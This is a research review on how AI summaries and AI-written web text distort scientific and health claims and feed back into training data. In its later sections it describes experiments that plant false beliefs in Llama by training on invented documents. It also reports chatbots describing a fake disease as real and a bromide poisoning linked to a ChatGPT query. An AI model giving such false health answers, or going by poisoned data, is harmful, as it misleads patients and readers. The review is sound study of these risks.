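Information can survive repeated rewriting. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave models work handover notes that each contained twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. The models had to pass on the complete note, not just the important parts. After six steps with a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% of the facts were still recoverable in every format tested. When the model was also told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, no facts were lost.

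A small model with 1.5 billion parameters did much worse, preserving between 61% and 82% of the facts after six steps, depending on the format. Zeng argues that the collapses in earlier experiments came from asking models to transform the text, and that passing a message along many times is not enough to cause them.

This is encouraging for software in which one AI agent passes information to another, but less so for summaries of science. A summary has to leave things out, and Zeng's notes contained names, quantities and deadlines rather than tentative findings. A model could copy every number in a trial report correctly and still change "may have reduced" to "reduced".

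Accurate copying also preserves errors already in the text. Zeng replaced one person's name with a false one halfway through some of the small model's chains. Three steps later, the false name remained in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. This was not a failure of reasoning, because nothing in the notes would have let the model detect the mistake. A model given a medical summary with the wrong dose would have the same problem unless it looked up the trial.

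### When AI articles become sources again

A chain has only one text at each step, whereas a writer on the web usually draws on several. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated this kind of recirculation with four models. In each of five rounds, two AI writers produced short articles from a packet of twelve items. Six items gave a false account of some fact, two gave the correct one, and two supplied context. From the third round, the remaining two were either the AI articles from the previous round or more outside material. The writers weren't told which account was correct.

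The twelve facts were simple, such as a birth date, the county a town belongs to, or the city where NASA held a briefing about Mars. In the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 85 of 96 articles when the writers received only outside material, and in 92 of 96 when AI articles were fed back as sources, a rise of 7.29 percentage points. Fewer articles explicitly endorsed the false claim when AI articles were fed back, 14 compared with 22, a fall of 8.33 points.

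These results can both be true because an article can repeat a claim without adopting it. The NASA briefing took place in Washington, and the false account put it in Houston. The sentences below are invented, but they follow Liu's categories:

| What an article might say | Contains the false claim | Endorses it | Rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The briefing took place in Washington. | No | No | No |
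| The briefing took place in Houston. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some posts claim the briefing was in Houston, but it was in Washington. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Some posts place the briefing in Houston and others in Washington. | Yes | No | No |

A checker who looked only for endorsement would score the last sentence the same as the first, but the next writer to use it would see "Houston" and no reason to reject it. In Liu's experiment, when AI articles were reused as sources, all eight final articles about the briefing included the false location, neither endorsing nor rejecting it. When AI articles were not reused, six of eight included it without rejecting it.

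The same could happen to a medical claim. A page that says "some sources report that the drug prevents strokes" is cautious and may accurately describe its sources. But if no trial has ever shown this effect, the page still keeps the claim in circulation, and a later model only has to drop "some sources report that" to present it as fact.

The evidence is stronger for the rise in false claims (95% interval 2.08 to 13.54 points) than for the fall in endorsement (95% interval −22.92 to 6.25 points). The fall could be due to chance, although a second AI judge also found one. One model, Kimi K2.6, accounted for six of the seven additional articles with a false claim. The other models had little room for an increase because they were already repeating the false claims in nearly every article. This reflects the experiment's design, in which the outside material contained three false accounts for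 every correct one. The experiment may therefore be more like the spread of a rumour than the spread of findings from a published trial with a few bad summaries.

Liu also tested whether editing the AI articles would stop the errors from spreading. The edits applied to articles that mentioned the false claim without endorsing or rejecting it, and replaced the specific detail with something vague, so that "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". Two models then wrote new articles from the edited and unedited versions. Across the twelve facts, the main judge found that 35 of 48 new articles included a false claim without rejecting it when the edits were not made, compared with 36 of 48 when they were. In a repeat, the count was 36 with and without the edits.

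The editing may have seemed to fail because the writers could still find the false detail in the six false items that kept arriving from outside. One model wrote that most posts placed the event in Houston. Only 28 of the 60 AI articles had been edited, because the rest contained no suitable passage or no edit that passed the checks. The result suggests that correcting one page does little while others repeat the error. It doesn't show what would happen if the AI article were the main source of the mistake. In one of the development cases, which involved a false quotation, removing the detail did stop one model from repeating it.

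### How much these experiments resemble the web

Most of the simulations repeat one instruction, whereas a trial's findings might pass through a summary, a blog post, a headline and then a chatbot's answer. Changing the instruction can matter more than repeating it many times. When Ghafouri and Ferrara sent an anxious social media post through their chains, an AI judge still classed 96% of the final versions as anxious after 100 steps. One further instruction, to share the message with a human reader, cut that to 27%, and most of the rest became hopeful. Chains with a fixed prompt could therefore underestimate how much real text changes, as well as overestimate it.

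A model that repeatedly rewrites its own output may settle into its usual phrasing, while a different model might change the wording again. Models with opposite tendencies could partly offset each other's changes, but it would be unwise to count on this because most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested on single sentences leaned towards greater certainty.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviewed 576 simulations of social behaviour with LLMs and found that many used agents with identical characters, no lasting memory or instructions that gave away the expected result. It also reran five well-known experiments under stricter conditions, and some of the reported effects vanished or reversed, including the decay of messages in the telephone game. This is a serious objection to using LLM chains as a model of human gossip, but it matters less here because an AI search tool that summarises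 a web page often has no personality or memory of earlier versions either. The reruns still show that the decay depends on the set-up.

The lack of human editors is harder to dismiss. A journalist or doctor who reads an AI draft may notice that "safe" is too strong and put back the warning. None of these experiments included anyone to make such corrections, and Ghafouri and Ferrara's human readers saw the text only at the end. The models in the chains also couldn't return to the original paper, as a careful writer would and an AI search tool sometimes can. Checking the abstract once could correct distortions that had built up over several rounds of summarising.

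However, people don't always go back to the original paper. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* covers how to spot authors who learn about a paper from an intermediary and then cite only the original. In Greenberg's network, the contradictory papers were available to every author for years. Being able to check the original is a safeguard only if someone does it, and the experiments don't measure how often people or AI tools do.

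Hardly any text goes through 100 rewrites, but the length of the chains is less of a problem because much of the loss in these experiments came early. The library story lost half of its hedges after one step, and the scientific sentences changed most at the first paraphrase. The first AI summary may distort a typical research finding more than all the later ones together, though this has been tested only on short texts.

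No study found so far follows a real AI summary from its first use to a final document, so Spitale and Germani's prediction about later reuse remains untested. A researcher could start from Greenberg's method by choosing one finding, collecting every page that reports it and recording how the wording changes. Greenberg could follow printed references, but a clinic that pastes a chatbot's answer into a leaflet may leave none, so a researcher would have to infer the connection from the wording.

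## How much AI-written science and health text people encounter online

Software can estimate how common AI-written text is across thousands of pages, although it is usually impossible to prove that a chatbot wrote a particular leaflet or web page. Three research teams have made such estimates for the web as a whole. Their figures give only a rough idea of how much distorted science text could be online, because none of the teams separated science and health pages from the rest, and an AI-written page may not distort anything.

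### Old pages and new ones

For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that scans the web about once a month. They took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 scans between January 2021 and July 2026 and ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that looks for wording more typical of LLMs than of people.

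In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among the sampled pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% did.

The 10% covers everything on the web that month, much of it years old, while the 35% covers only what people have added since ChatGPT appeared. Suppose a website has 100 human-written pages and its owner adds 20 a year, 7 of them (35%) written by AI. AI-written pages would make up 6% of the site after one year, 10% after two and 13% after three, even though their share of new pages stays at 35%.

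Something similar may be happening on the real web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an October 2026 study, cites an analysis by the company Graphite in which AI's share of new English-language articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. But the study itself estimates that AI's share of all pages rose by 8.1 percentage points a year after January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

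The 35% is the less certain of Pew Research Center's two figures, because only 10% to 15% of the pages in each scan have a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample. Pew therefore applies the figure only to dated pages.

Dolezal and colleagues also found 35%, for websites newly published by mid-2025, using the Internet Archive instead of Common Crawl. The match is limited confirmation because Pew's 35% includes pages from 2023, when AI text was still fairly rare, while Dolezal's covers only sites that were new in 2025. Both teams also used detectors from Pangram, so a flaw in the company's methods could affect both results.

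### What detectors get wrong

Detectors can flag human-written pages and miss LLM-written ones. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was available, and most of those were probably false alarms. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, about 90 of the 1,000 pages it flagged in July 2026 were false alarms, which would barely change the overall estimate.

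Pew also ran 62,370 of its pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the first detector on 96% of them. Because most pages show no sign of AI, two detectors that flagged pages at random, at about the same rates, would have agreed on roughly 90%. The agreement beyond chance was moderate (a kappa of 0.61), so the detectors are more useful for following a trend than for judging a single page.

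*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tries to correct for detectors' false alarms, using scans from before 2022, and for the AI writing they miss, using texts of known origin. After applying these corrections to 5.1 million pages in many languages, the researchers estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. For English pages alone, the estimate was 33%.

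That is more than three times the 10% Pew found for English pages a month earlier, using the same archive and partly the same detector. One likely reason is the correction for missed AI text. Another is that the researchers counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excluded login pages and others that consist mostly of menus. Pew describes no such minimum, so its sample probably includes more pages with little writing, which would lower its share of AI text.

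The two studies agree more closely on which kinds of site have the most AI text. The table shows the percentage of pages with signs of AI writing or editing, grouped by the ending of the site's address.

| Address | Pew Research Center, early 2021 | Pew Research Center, 2026 | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| .org | 0.8 | 4.6 | 14.6 |
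| .edu | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| .gov | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.8 |

The 2021 column measures false alarms, since hardly anyone was publishing LLM text then. Pew's 2026 figure for .gov represents about five of 669 pages, too few to show any increase in AI text on government sites. The corrected estimates do show an increase there, from 2.5% in early 2024.

Domain endings are a poor guide to health information. US government health agencies and university hospitals often use .gov and .edu, so a reader who sticks to those endings will probably see less AI text. But many other hospitals, charities and commercial health sites use .com or .org, and most health services outside the United States use none of these four endings.

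### Well-linked and poorly linked sites

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* also sorted websites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. The two lowest groups, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, accounted for 78.8% of the growth in AI text between December 2021 and August 2026.

Those two groups also contain 70.5% of all the pages, so their share of the growth is only slightly larger than their share of the web. AI text has reached the best-linked sites too, so it isn't confined to pages that few people will see. In August 2026 it appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Wix, Yahoo and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% of those in the lowest group.

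PageRank approximates how much time someone who followed links at random would spend on each site, so it can also give a rough idea of exposure. Weighting the study's figures by PageRank suggests that such a person would find AI text on roughly 16% to 21% of pages, compared with 24% if every page counted equally. This estimate is rough because it uses PageRank shares averaged over several years, and because people mostly reach health pages by searching.

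### Why the fact-check could miss distorted science

Dolezal and colleagues found no sign that the web became less accurate as AI text spread. To test this, they had GPT-4o mini read the first 6,000 characters of each page and extract up to five factual claims. They told the model to choose specific, self-contained statements and to leave out opinions, predictions and anything vague. Fifty people recruited online then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. The researchers counted only refuted claims as errors.

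This procedure could catch a wrong date or an invented statistic, but it would miss most of the distortions described in earlier sections, for three reasons:

- The extraction step may remove them. A sentence such as "the drug may help some patients" is vague, so the model might skip it. It might also turn the sentence into the firmer "the drug helps patients", and then the checkers would be judging a claim that the page did not make.
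- The checkers judged whether a claim was true, not whether it matched a particular study, so a broadened claim such as LLaMA's dulaglutide sentence could pass.
- An overbroad claim often has no evidence against it. If researchers tested a treatment only in nurses, nobody may know whether it works in other shift workers. The right verdict would be "not enough evidence", which did not count as an error.

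The test was also small. Each person checked claims from five articles, so together they covered at most 250 articles, or about eight for each of the 33 months in the study. With no more than about 40 claims a month, a few unusual pages could noticeably change the error rate, and the test could have missed even a large increase in overstated health claims.

The study counted links and found no significant decline as AI text spread, although about 70% of the people surveyed thought that online articles increasingly gave answers without links to other sites. It did not test whether the linked pages supported the text, which is often the weak point in AI search answers.

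### From web pages to readers

A count of web pages leaves out chatbot conversations, which rarely appear in a public archive. About half of US adults use chatbots and 24% use them every day, according to Bestvater and colleagues. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites March 2026 survey results in which about a third of US adults said they used AI for health information or advice. Of those who did, 65% said wanting a quick answer was a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately.

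Search engines show AI-written text to people who never chose to use AI. Google showed an AI Overview for about 14% of Xu and colleagues' trending searches and 96% of Agnoli and colleagues' health questions. The health questions were longer than most people's searches, and the two studies took place months apart, so the difference in subject may not explain the whole gap. But someone who asks Google a detailed medical question is now very likely to see an AI-written answer, even if people wrote every page listed below it.

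Ranking also affects what people read. If search engines favoured AI-written pages, those pages could dominate the first screen of results even if they made up a small part of the web. Search results would contain less AI text than an average page count suggests if the engines favoured well-linked sites instead. Similarly, an AI search tool that ranked the smooth, uniform style of LLM text higher would use more of that text in new answers. The web studies measured how much AI text was available, so they cannot show whether search systems favour it.

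People also come across AI health text without looking for it. On the social network X, for example, anyone scrolling past a post about vaccines may see a reply that the chatbot Grok wrote for another user. DeVerna and colleagues argue that the effects of all this exposure are largely invisible. Doctors record their advice in patients' files, and harmful drugs lead to official reports, but usually only the user and the company that runs the chatbot can see its answers.

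DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. He replaced the salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors didn't learn that he had consulted ChatGPT until days into his treatment, and they could not recover the conversation, so no one can tell whether the chatbot recommended eating bromide, mentioned it in another context or gave a warning that he missed. One case also can't show how often such harm occurs. DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their own records, and independent researchers to have access to the systems, so that both questions could be answered.

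### Fewer hedges in research abstracts

AI text may also be changing the papers that later summaries start from. *SciZoom* reports that hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, which is one possible sign of this. It covers 44,946 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025.

A typical abstract in the collection has 177 words, so this is a fall from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Machine-learning researchers already hedged rarely before the decline. The decline was larger at NeurIPS (31%) than at ICLR (21%), but it appeared at both conferences, so a change in the mix of conferences does not fully explain it.

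Some stock phrases became much more common. "Existing methods often" appeared in 10 of the 16,754 earlier abstracts and 174 of the 28,192 later ones, about ten times the earlier rate. This fits with heavy use of LLMs for writing, but authors also copy each other's phrases.

The researchers' main argument that AI editing caused the decline in hedges is that assertive words did not become more common. They would have expected those words to increase if the field had become bolder. But reviewers who had become impatient with "may", or authors who cut it to save space, could have produced the same pattern.

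The size of the fall in hedging also suggests that AI editing may not be the whole explanation. *SciZoom* cites an earlier estimate that LLMs had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If only those abstracts had changed, they would have had to lose nearly all their hedges to produce an overall fall of 22.8%. The models that Belem and colleagues tested changed the certainty of only 15% to 25% of the claims matched in abstracts. Researchers who publish at these conferences may well use LLMs more than other computer scientists, especially in 2025, which would make AI editing a more plausible explanation.

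The researchers limit their conclusion to machine learning. The estimate they cite was much lower for mathematics (7.7%) and Nature portfolio journals (8.9%), so medical abstracts may have changed less.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease called "bixonimania" to see whether LLMs would pick it up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team began writing about it in early 2024, in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). The supposed disease caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, and the team blamed it on blue light from screens.

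The papers contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, an invented disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers came after people asked about the disease by name, which might prompt a chatbot to answer as if it were real. Others came after questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, and these are better evidence that the chatbots had picked up the invented material.

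A medical journal then published a paper that treated the disease as real. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. When discussing screen time, they cited one of the fake preprints and described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of this condition linked to blue light, with research on how it worked under way. The claim does not affect their own measurements, but a reader or an LLM could now cite a journal article for a disease that does not exist.

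The publication of the fake papers, the chatbots' answers and the journal citation are all documented. The connections between them are less clear:

- How the chatbots learned of the disease. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how training data affects LLMs. But the answers appeared within months of the first posts, and developers usually finish collecting training data well before they release a model. A live web search is at least as likely.
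- Which text they used. The preprint that Banchhor and colleagues cite has an identifier beginning with 202405, which suggests that it went online in May 2024. If so, it was too late to influence the April answers, and the blog posts or the other preprint must have been the source.
- How the doctors found the preprint. They may have used a chatbot, a search engine or a database. Their citation suggests that they had not read the paper closely, which researchers managed to do long before LLMs.

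### A phrase from a bad scan

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has no scientific meaning. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s. The software used to digitise them read across the gap between two columns and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" turned up decades later in papers by Iranian scientists from 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues think a separate translation error produced it, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. Both papers appeared before GPT-3, so chatbots did not start the problem.

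To find out when LLMs learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave several of them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. From what is known about the models' training data, the researchers identified Common Crawl as the most likely source, but OpenAI has not published the full details needed to confirm this.

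By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. The completion test shows that a model could have supplied it to the later ones, but it may instead have been copied. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that investigators of research fraud treat such phrases as a sign of paper mills, businesses that sell fake or low-quality papers. One investigator, Alexander Magazinov, suggested that an AI model had produced the phrase and that a network of fraudsters had then plagiarised it from paper to paper.

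Reviewers and editors at several journals missed the phrase before a Russian chemist noticed it in a paper in 2022. Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024, citing several problems, including a compromised review process. When Retraction Watch asked about another paper, on cellulose made by bacteria, Elsevier said its editor was content with the phrase as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

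Both cases show that an error can move between web pages, AI systems and journals, but neither measures how often LLMs distort real findings. AI systems were unusually likely to get bixonimania wrong because in early 2024 there was little or no accurate text about it to outweigh the fake papers. A real drug trial usually has an abstract, a press release and other coverage that could correct a bad summary. Investigators could follow these two errors only because the words were so strange. A page that drops "may" from a trial's conclusion contains only ordinary words, so no one can search for every such page.

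## Whether distorted summaries affect later models through training data

Most of the evidence on whether distorted summaries affect later models is indirect, because researchers cannot trace the effect of a "may" dropped from a summary into a model. The evidence comes from developers' accounts of how they assembled a training corpus (the text a model learns from) and from experiments that add invented facts to one.

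### How a web page enters a training corpus

Collecting training data starts with crawling, in which software copies public web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* describes the public web as the largest source of text for training language models. A free page about a drug trial is easy to copy, while the trial report itself may be behind a paywall.

Software then removes exact copies, which are easy to find, and near-copies, which it usually finds by checking how many short runs of words two pages share. For example, the invented sentences "Bright light improves alertness in night-shift nurses" and "Nurses who work nights are more alert under bright lamps" make the same claim but share no run of three words, so such a program would keep both. If a page copied a study's abstract but left out the word "may", the program would probably keep only one of the two, and nothing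 in the method favours the hedged version.

The next step is quality filtering. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) used a small classifier to score web pages and kept roughly the top tenth. They used another model to rate rewritten text on 13 qualities, such as coherence, topic focus and novelty. A fluent page that overstates a trial's results could score well on all of these.

Filters can also misjudge whether a page is useful. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model, some translated adverts and everyday conversations scored highly for quality, which NVIDIA noticed only after training had begun. For one scientific dataset, the company selected texts that rated highly for technical correctness. Rating correctness is a better safeguard, but a rater without the original trial can't tell that a page omits the 26 weeks.

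Finally, developers decide how much weight each source gets, often by repeating the text they value most. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes repeating one largely synthetic collection five times. The collection, from NVIDIA, included rewritten Wikipedia articles and made up 5.9% of the first phase of training.

A page that overstates a finding can therefore pass the first three steps if it is public, freshly worded and well written. Weighting may then raise or lower its share of the training data, depending on what the developer chooses to repeat.

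### One hedged paper and nine pages

Suppose a study reports that bright light "may have improved alertness" in nurses, and nine web pages based on it say that bright light improves alertness. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | Copies with "may" | Copies without "may" | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | 1 | 9 | All ten documents are free to read. |
| Duplicate removal | 1 | 8 | Two pages had the same text. |
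| Quality filtering | 1 | 6 | Two pages were mostly adverts. |
| Weighting | 2 | 6 | The developer repeats papers but not web pages. |

Although the developer has favoured the paper, three-quarters of the copies in the corpus omit the hedge "may". A model that reproduced these proportions would include "may" in a quarter of its answers. At a temperature of 0, it would never include the word, because it would always choose the most likely wording. If a paywall kept the paper out of the corpus, none of the copies would contain the hedge.

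In real training data, a full paper may repeat a caveat in several places, so one document can give a model several examples of it. The model also learns from thousands of other studies how researchers usually describe a small trial.

### Text that developers rewrite on purpose

Some AI-written versions of a text enter training data without appearing on a website. Developers are running short of good human-written text, so they have LLMs rephrase what they already have.

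Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a large Chinese model, gives evidence that rewording a text helps a model learn the facts in it. The team trained an early version of the model on wiki text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. It answered 23.76% correctly after ten passes through the original text, 27.39% after ten passes through one rewritten version, and 28.94% after a single pass through ten different rewrites. If the same holds for distorted claims, a model would learn an overstated finding better from nine rewordings than from nine identical copies.

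*Physics of Language Models* (2026) also cites rewriting as a likely reason for the strong results of one NVIDIA web corpus. In NVIDIA's own comparison, models trained on that corpus averaged 60.1 across ten tasks, against 57.0 and 53.2 for models trained on two rival collections.

To make training data for its language model Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA applied five rewriting prompts to web pages of medium-high quality and produced 2.1 trillion new tokens (words or parts of words). It also had a model revise English Wikipedia for clarity and formatting, and removed the references, notes and external links. As a result, someone who doubts a sentence in the revised text can't use it to look up the trial that the original article cited.

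For another dataset, NVIDIA gave a model extracts from scientific texts and had it write difficult questions inspired by them. The model then answered the questions without seeing the extracts. These 4.3 million examples may be good for training models to reason, but the answers weren't written from a source text, so they can't be checked for faithfulness to one.

Developers do check some of this rewriting, though the checks they describe are not designed to catch changes in scope or certainty:

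- Kimi Team compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source, and called this an initial quality check. The report lists keeping facts accurate across different subjects as an unsolved challenge.
- NVIDIA checked rewritten computer code for syntax errors. Its account of the training data describes no similar check on rewritten prose.
- *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measured similarity of meaning and whether names survived. "Dulaglutide may help" and "dulaglutide helps" contain the same name.
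- *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) judged rewriting methods by training a model on 21 billion tokens and measuring its performance. A model can do well on general benchmarks without knowing that a trial covered only nurses.

Yu and Xiong trained a small model to rewrite web pages, rewarding it for keeping the original's meaning and structure without making it much longer. Its rewrites kept 95% of the key points in the originals. When the rewriting model was trained without the rewards for faithfulness, models trained on its output scored lower on benchmarks, which gives developers a practical reason to care about faithfulness.

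Even these rewards can miss distortions. The length rule penalised a rewrite only if it was more than 1.25 times as long as the original, so it would not penalise cutting "in night-shift nurses". The similarity rule required a score of at least 0.65, and a sentence that had lost only "may" would probably score well above that. A simple request to rewrite, without this special training, tended to produce shorter text that read like a summary, and shortening is one way findings lose their conditions.

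Rewriting can also allow pages that the filter would have rejected to pass. Of the rewritten pages that Yu and Xiong's classifier rated as high quality, 63.5% came from originals it had rated below the cut-off. Their model made pages easier to learn from by fixing grammar, improving the flow and removing adverts, but it did not add evidence. A badly written page with an overstated health claim could therefore fail the filter originally and pass after rewriting.

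### Model collapse, and losses without it

The best-known worry about AI-written training text is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy over successive models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI agents, explains that each model produces rare facts and unusual phrasing less often than they appear in its training text. The next model, trained on that output, has fewer examples of them to learn from, so the loss grows.

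Chance alone can remove a rare detail from training data. Suppose 1% of a model's sentences about a drug mention that researchers tested it only in adults. If a developer trains the next model on 100 of those sentences chosen at random, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the restriction. If none does, the next model can't learn the restriction from that sample, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

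Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2024, when they trained successive models on their predecessors' output. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the two stages they described. A model first loses rare information (early collapse), and then its output narrows until it no longer reflects the variety of the original data (late collapse).

In *Is model collapse inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers can avoid model collapse if they add generated text to the human-written text at each round of training instead of replacing it. Adding text is closer to how the web works, since old pages often stay online as new ones appear.

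Researchers still disagree about how much generated text is harmful:

| Work | Finding |
|---|---|
| A mathematical result cited in *Context Collapse* | As little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. |
| *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) | Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% synthetic data. Larger models tolerated about twice the share that smaller ones did. |
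| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) | One round of training on synthetic text did not necessarily make a model worse, and some mixtures helped. Textbook-style synthetic text did show signs of collapse. |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the mathematical result is about whether progress stops, while the experiments measured how well particular models performed. *Context Collapse* also cites an objection that researchers have used "model collapse" to mean several different kinds of failure.

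None of this settles whether particular findings lose their qualifications, because that could happen in a model with no sign of collapse. Suppose a developer keeps all the human-written text, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues would advise, and adds an equal amount of generated text in each of four rounds. Human-written text is then a fifth of the corpus. The hedged paper is still there, but so may be several unhedged versions of it. The finished model could write fluently, do well on benchmarks and still state without qualification that bright light improves alertness.

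### How often a claim must appear

Counting how often a real claim occurs in trillions of words is hard, so some researchers invent claims. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made up 2,048 facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". They mixed differently worded documents about each fact into the training text of new models, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

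Without any exposure to a fact, the models' accuracy was little better than chance. It then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each additional document added less than the one before. The main experiments used no more than 1,000 exposures in each language. On a curve of this shape, a few dozen new pages about a minor trial could affect a model's answers about it more than the same number about coffee or statins, which thousands of pages already cover. The curve may look different in commercial models, which are far larger.

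Studies of real facts show a similar pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appeared in the training text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. But frequency is not the only factor, since models in *LMEnt* (2025) learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times.

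Replacing a fact a model has already learned seems to take more text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents that supported false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model typically began to answer in line with a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and plausible claims were easier to instill than absurd ones. After 40,000 documents, the model often used the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged.

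These experiments show that models are sensitive to false text, but they cannot show how often ordinary summaries cause harm. Slocum and colleagues further trained an existing model on documents that all agreed with one another, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. On the real web, pages about one trial are a tiny part of the corpus and often disagree. Fewer pages might be enough to make a model overstate a finding than to teach it a false one, because a model that has learned of a drug's benefit needs to change very little to present that benefit as certain. The experiments did not test this.

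When sources conflict, a human reader might trust the journal over a website. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured the more frequent claim, and other work in which models favoured sources that looked more reliable. In their own tests, adding or removing the names of respected people and institutions made little difference. That result only partly applies to the hedged paper and its nine derived pages, because the documents in each test all supported the same claim.

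The effect of distorted summaries may also depend on their language. In Gaber and colleagues' small English–Arabic model, seeing a fact in one language helped with questions in the other only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. A carefully hedged English paper would do little to correct overstated Arabic pages in such a model. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, false claims learned from English documents affected answers in Arabic, Russian, Spanish and Korean just as strongly. Llama's larger size may explain some of this difference, as may the fact that it had already completed its original training.

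### Whether models learn doubt along with the claim

The closest test of this used explicit warnings instead of hedges. Slocum and colleagues placed a notice at the top of every invented document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also identified the false parts. These warnings weakened the model's acceptance of absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. When asked directly, the model could use the warnings to identify the documents as unreliable, but it had still learned the claims.

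If models treat hedges in the same way, they could learn almost the same thing from a page saying that bright light "may" help as from one saying that it does. But a warning at the top of a document is easier to separate from the claim than a "may" inside the sentence. Models are trained to predict words in order, which directly encourages them to learn "may improve" as a phrase. The experiment shows that a model can learn a clearly labelled false claim without learning that it is false, but not whether the same happens with ordinary scientific hedges.

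Training text also affects how often a model expresses doubt in general. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models of Classical Chinese, English and Japanese on real and invented subjects. How often they expressed uncertainty followed the conventions of their training text, and none expressed it significantly more on unfamiliar questions. GPT-2 XL, for example, assigned much lower probabilities to invented history than to real history, so it distinguished the two to some extent, but it expressed no more doubt about the invented history. The paper attributes one model's confident tone partly to Wikipedia, where writers rarely hedge.

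These were old, small models without the later training that shapes commercial chatbots. Even so, the results suggest that training on many unhedged summaries could make a model less likely to hedge about findings the summaries don't mention, in addition to teaching it overstated versions of those they do.

### Filters, full papers and retrieval

*Context Collapse* lists removing AI-written text from training data as one defence, and *SynthSentry* (2026) is an attempt to detect such text. Removing it could reduce the number of rewordings of a single claim. But a filter for AI text would also discard faithful summaries and leave exaggerated press releases written by people, because whether a person or an AI wrote a summary is a poor guide to whether it kept the finding's conditions. Developers who pay for trillions of tokens of rewritten text are also unlikely to remove all AI writing.

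A more direct remedy is to include the papers themselves in the training data. *Africa-Papers* (Owusu, 2026) collects 844,807 full-text papers for training, totaling 10.15 billion tokens. That is about 12,000 tokens per paper, enough for the methods, limitations and discussion that a short summary leaves out. But the collection is only about half a percent as large as NVIDIA's 2.1 trillion rewritten tokens, so a developer might have to repeat papers many times to give them much weight.

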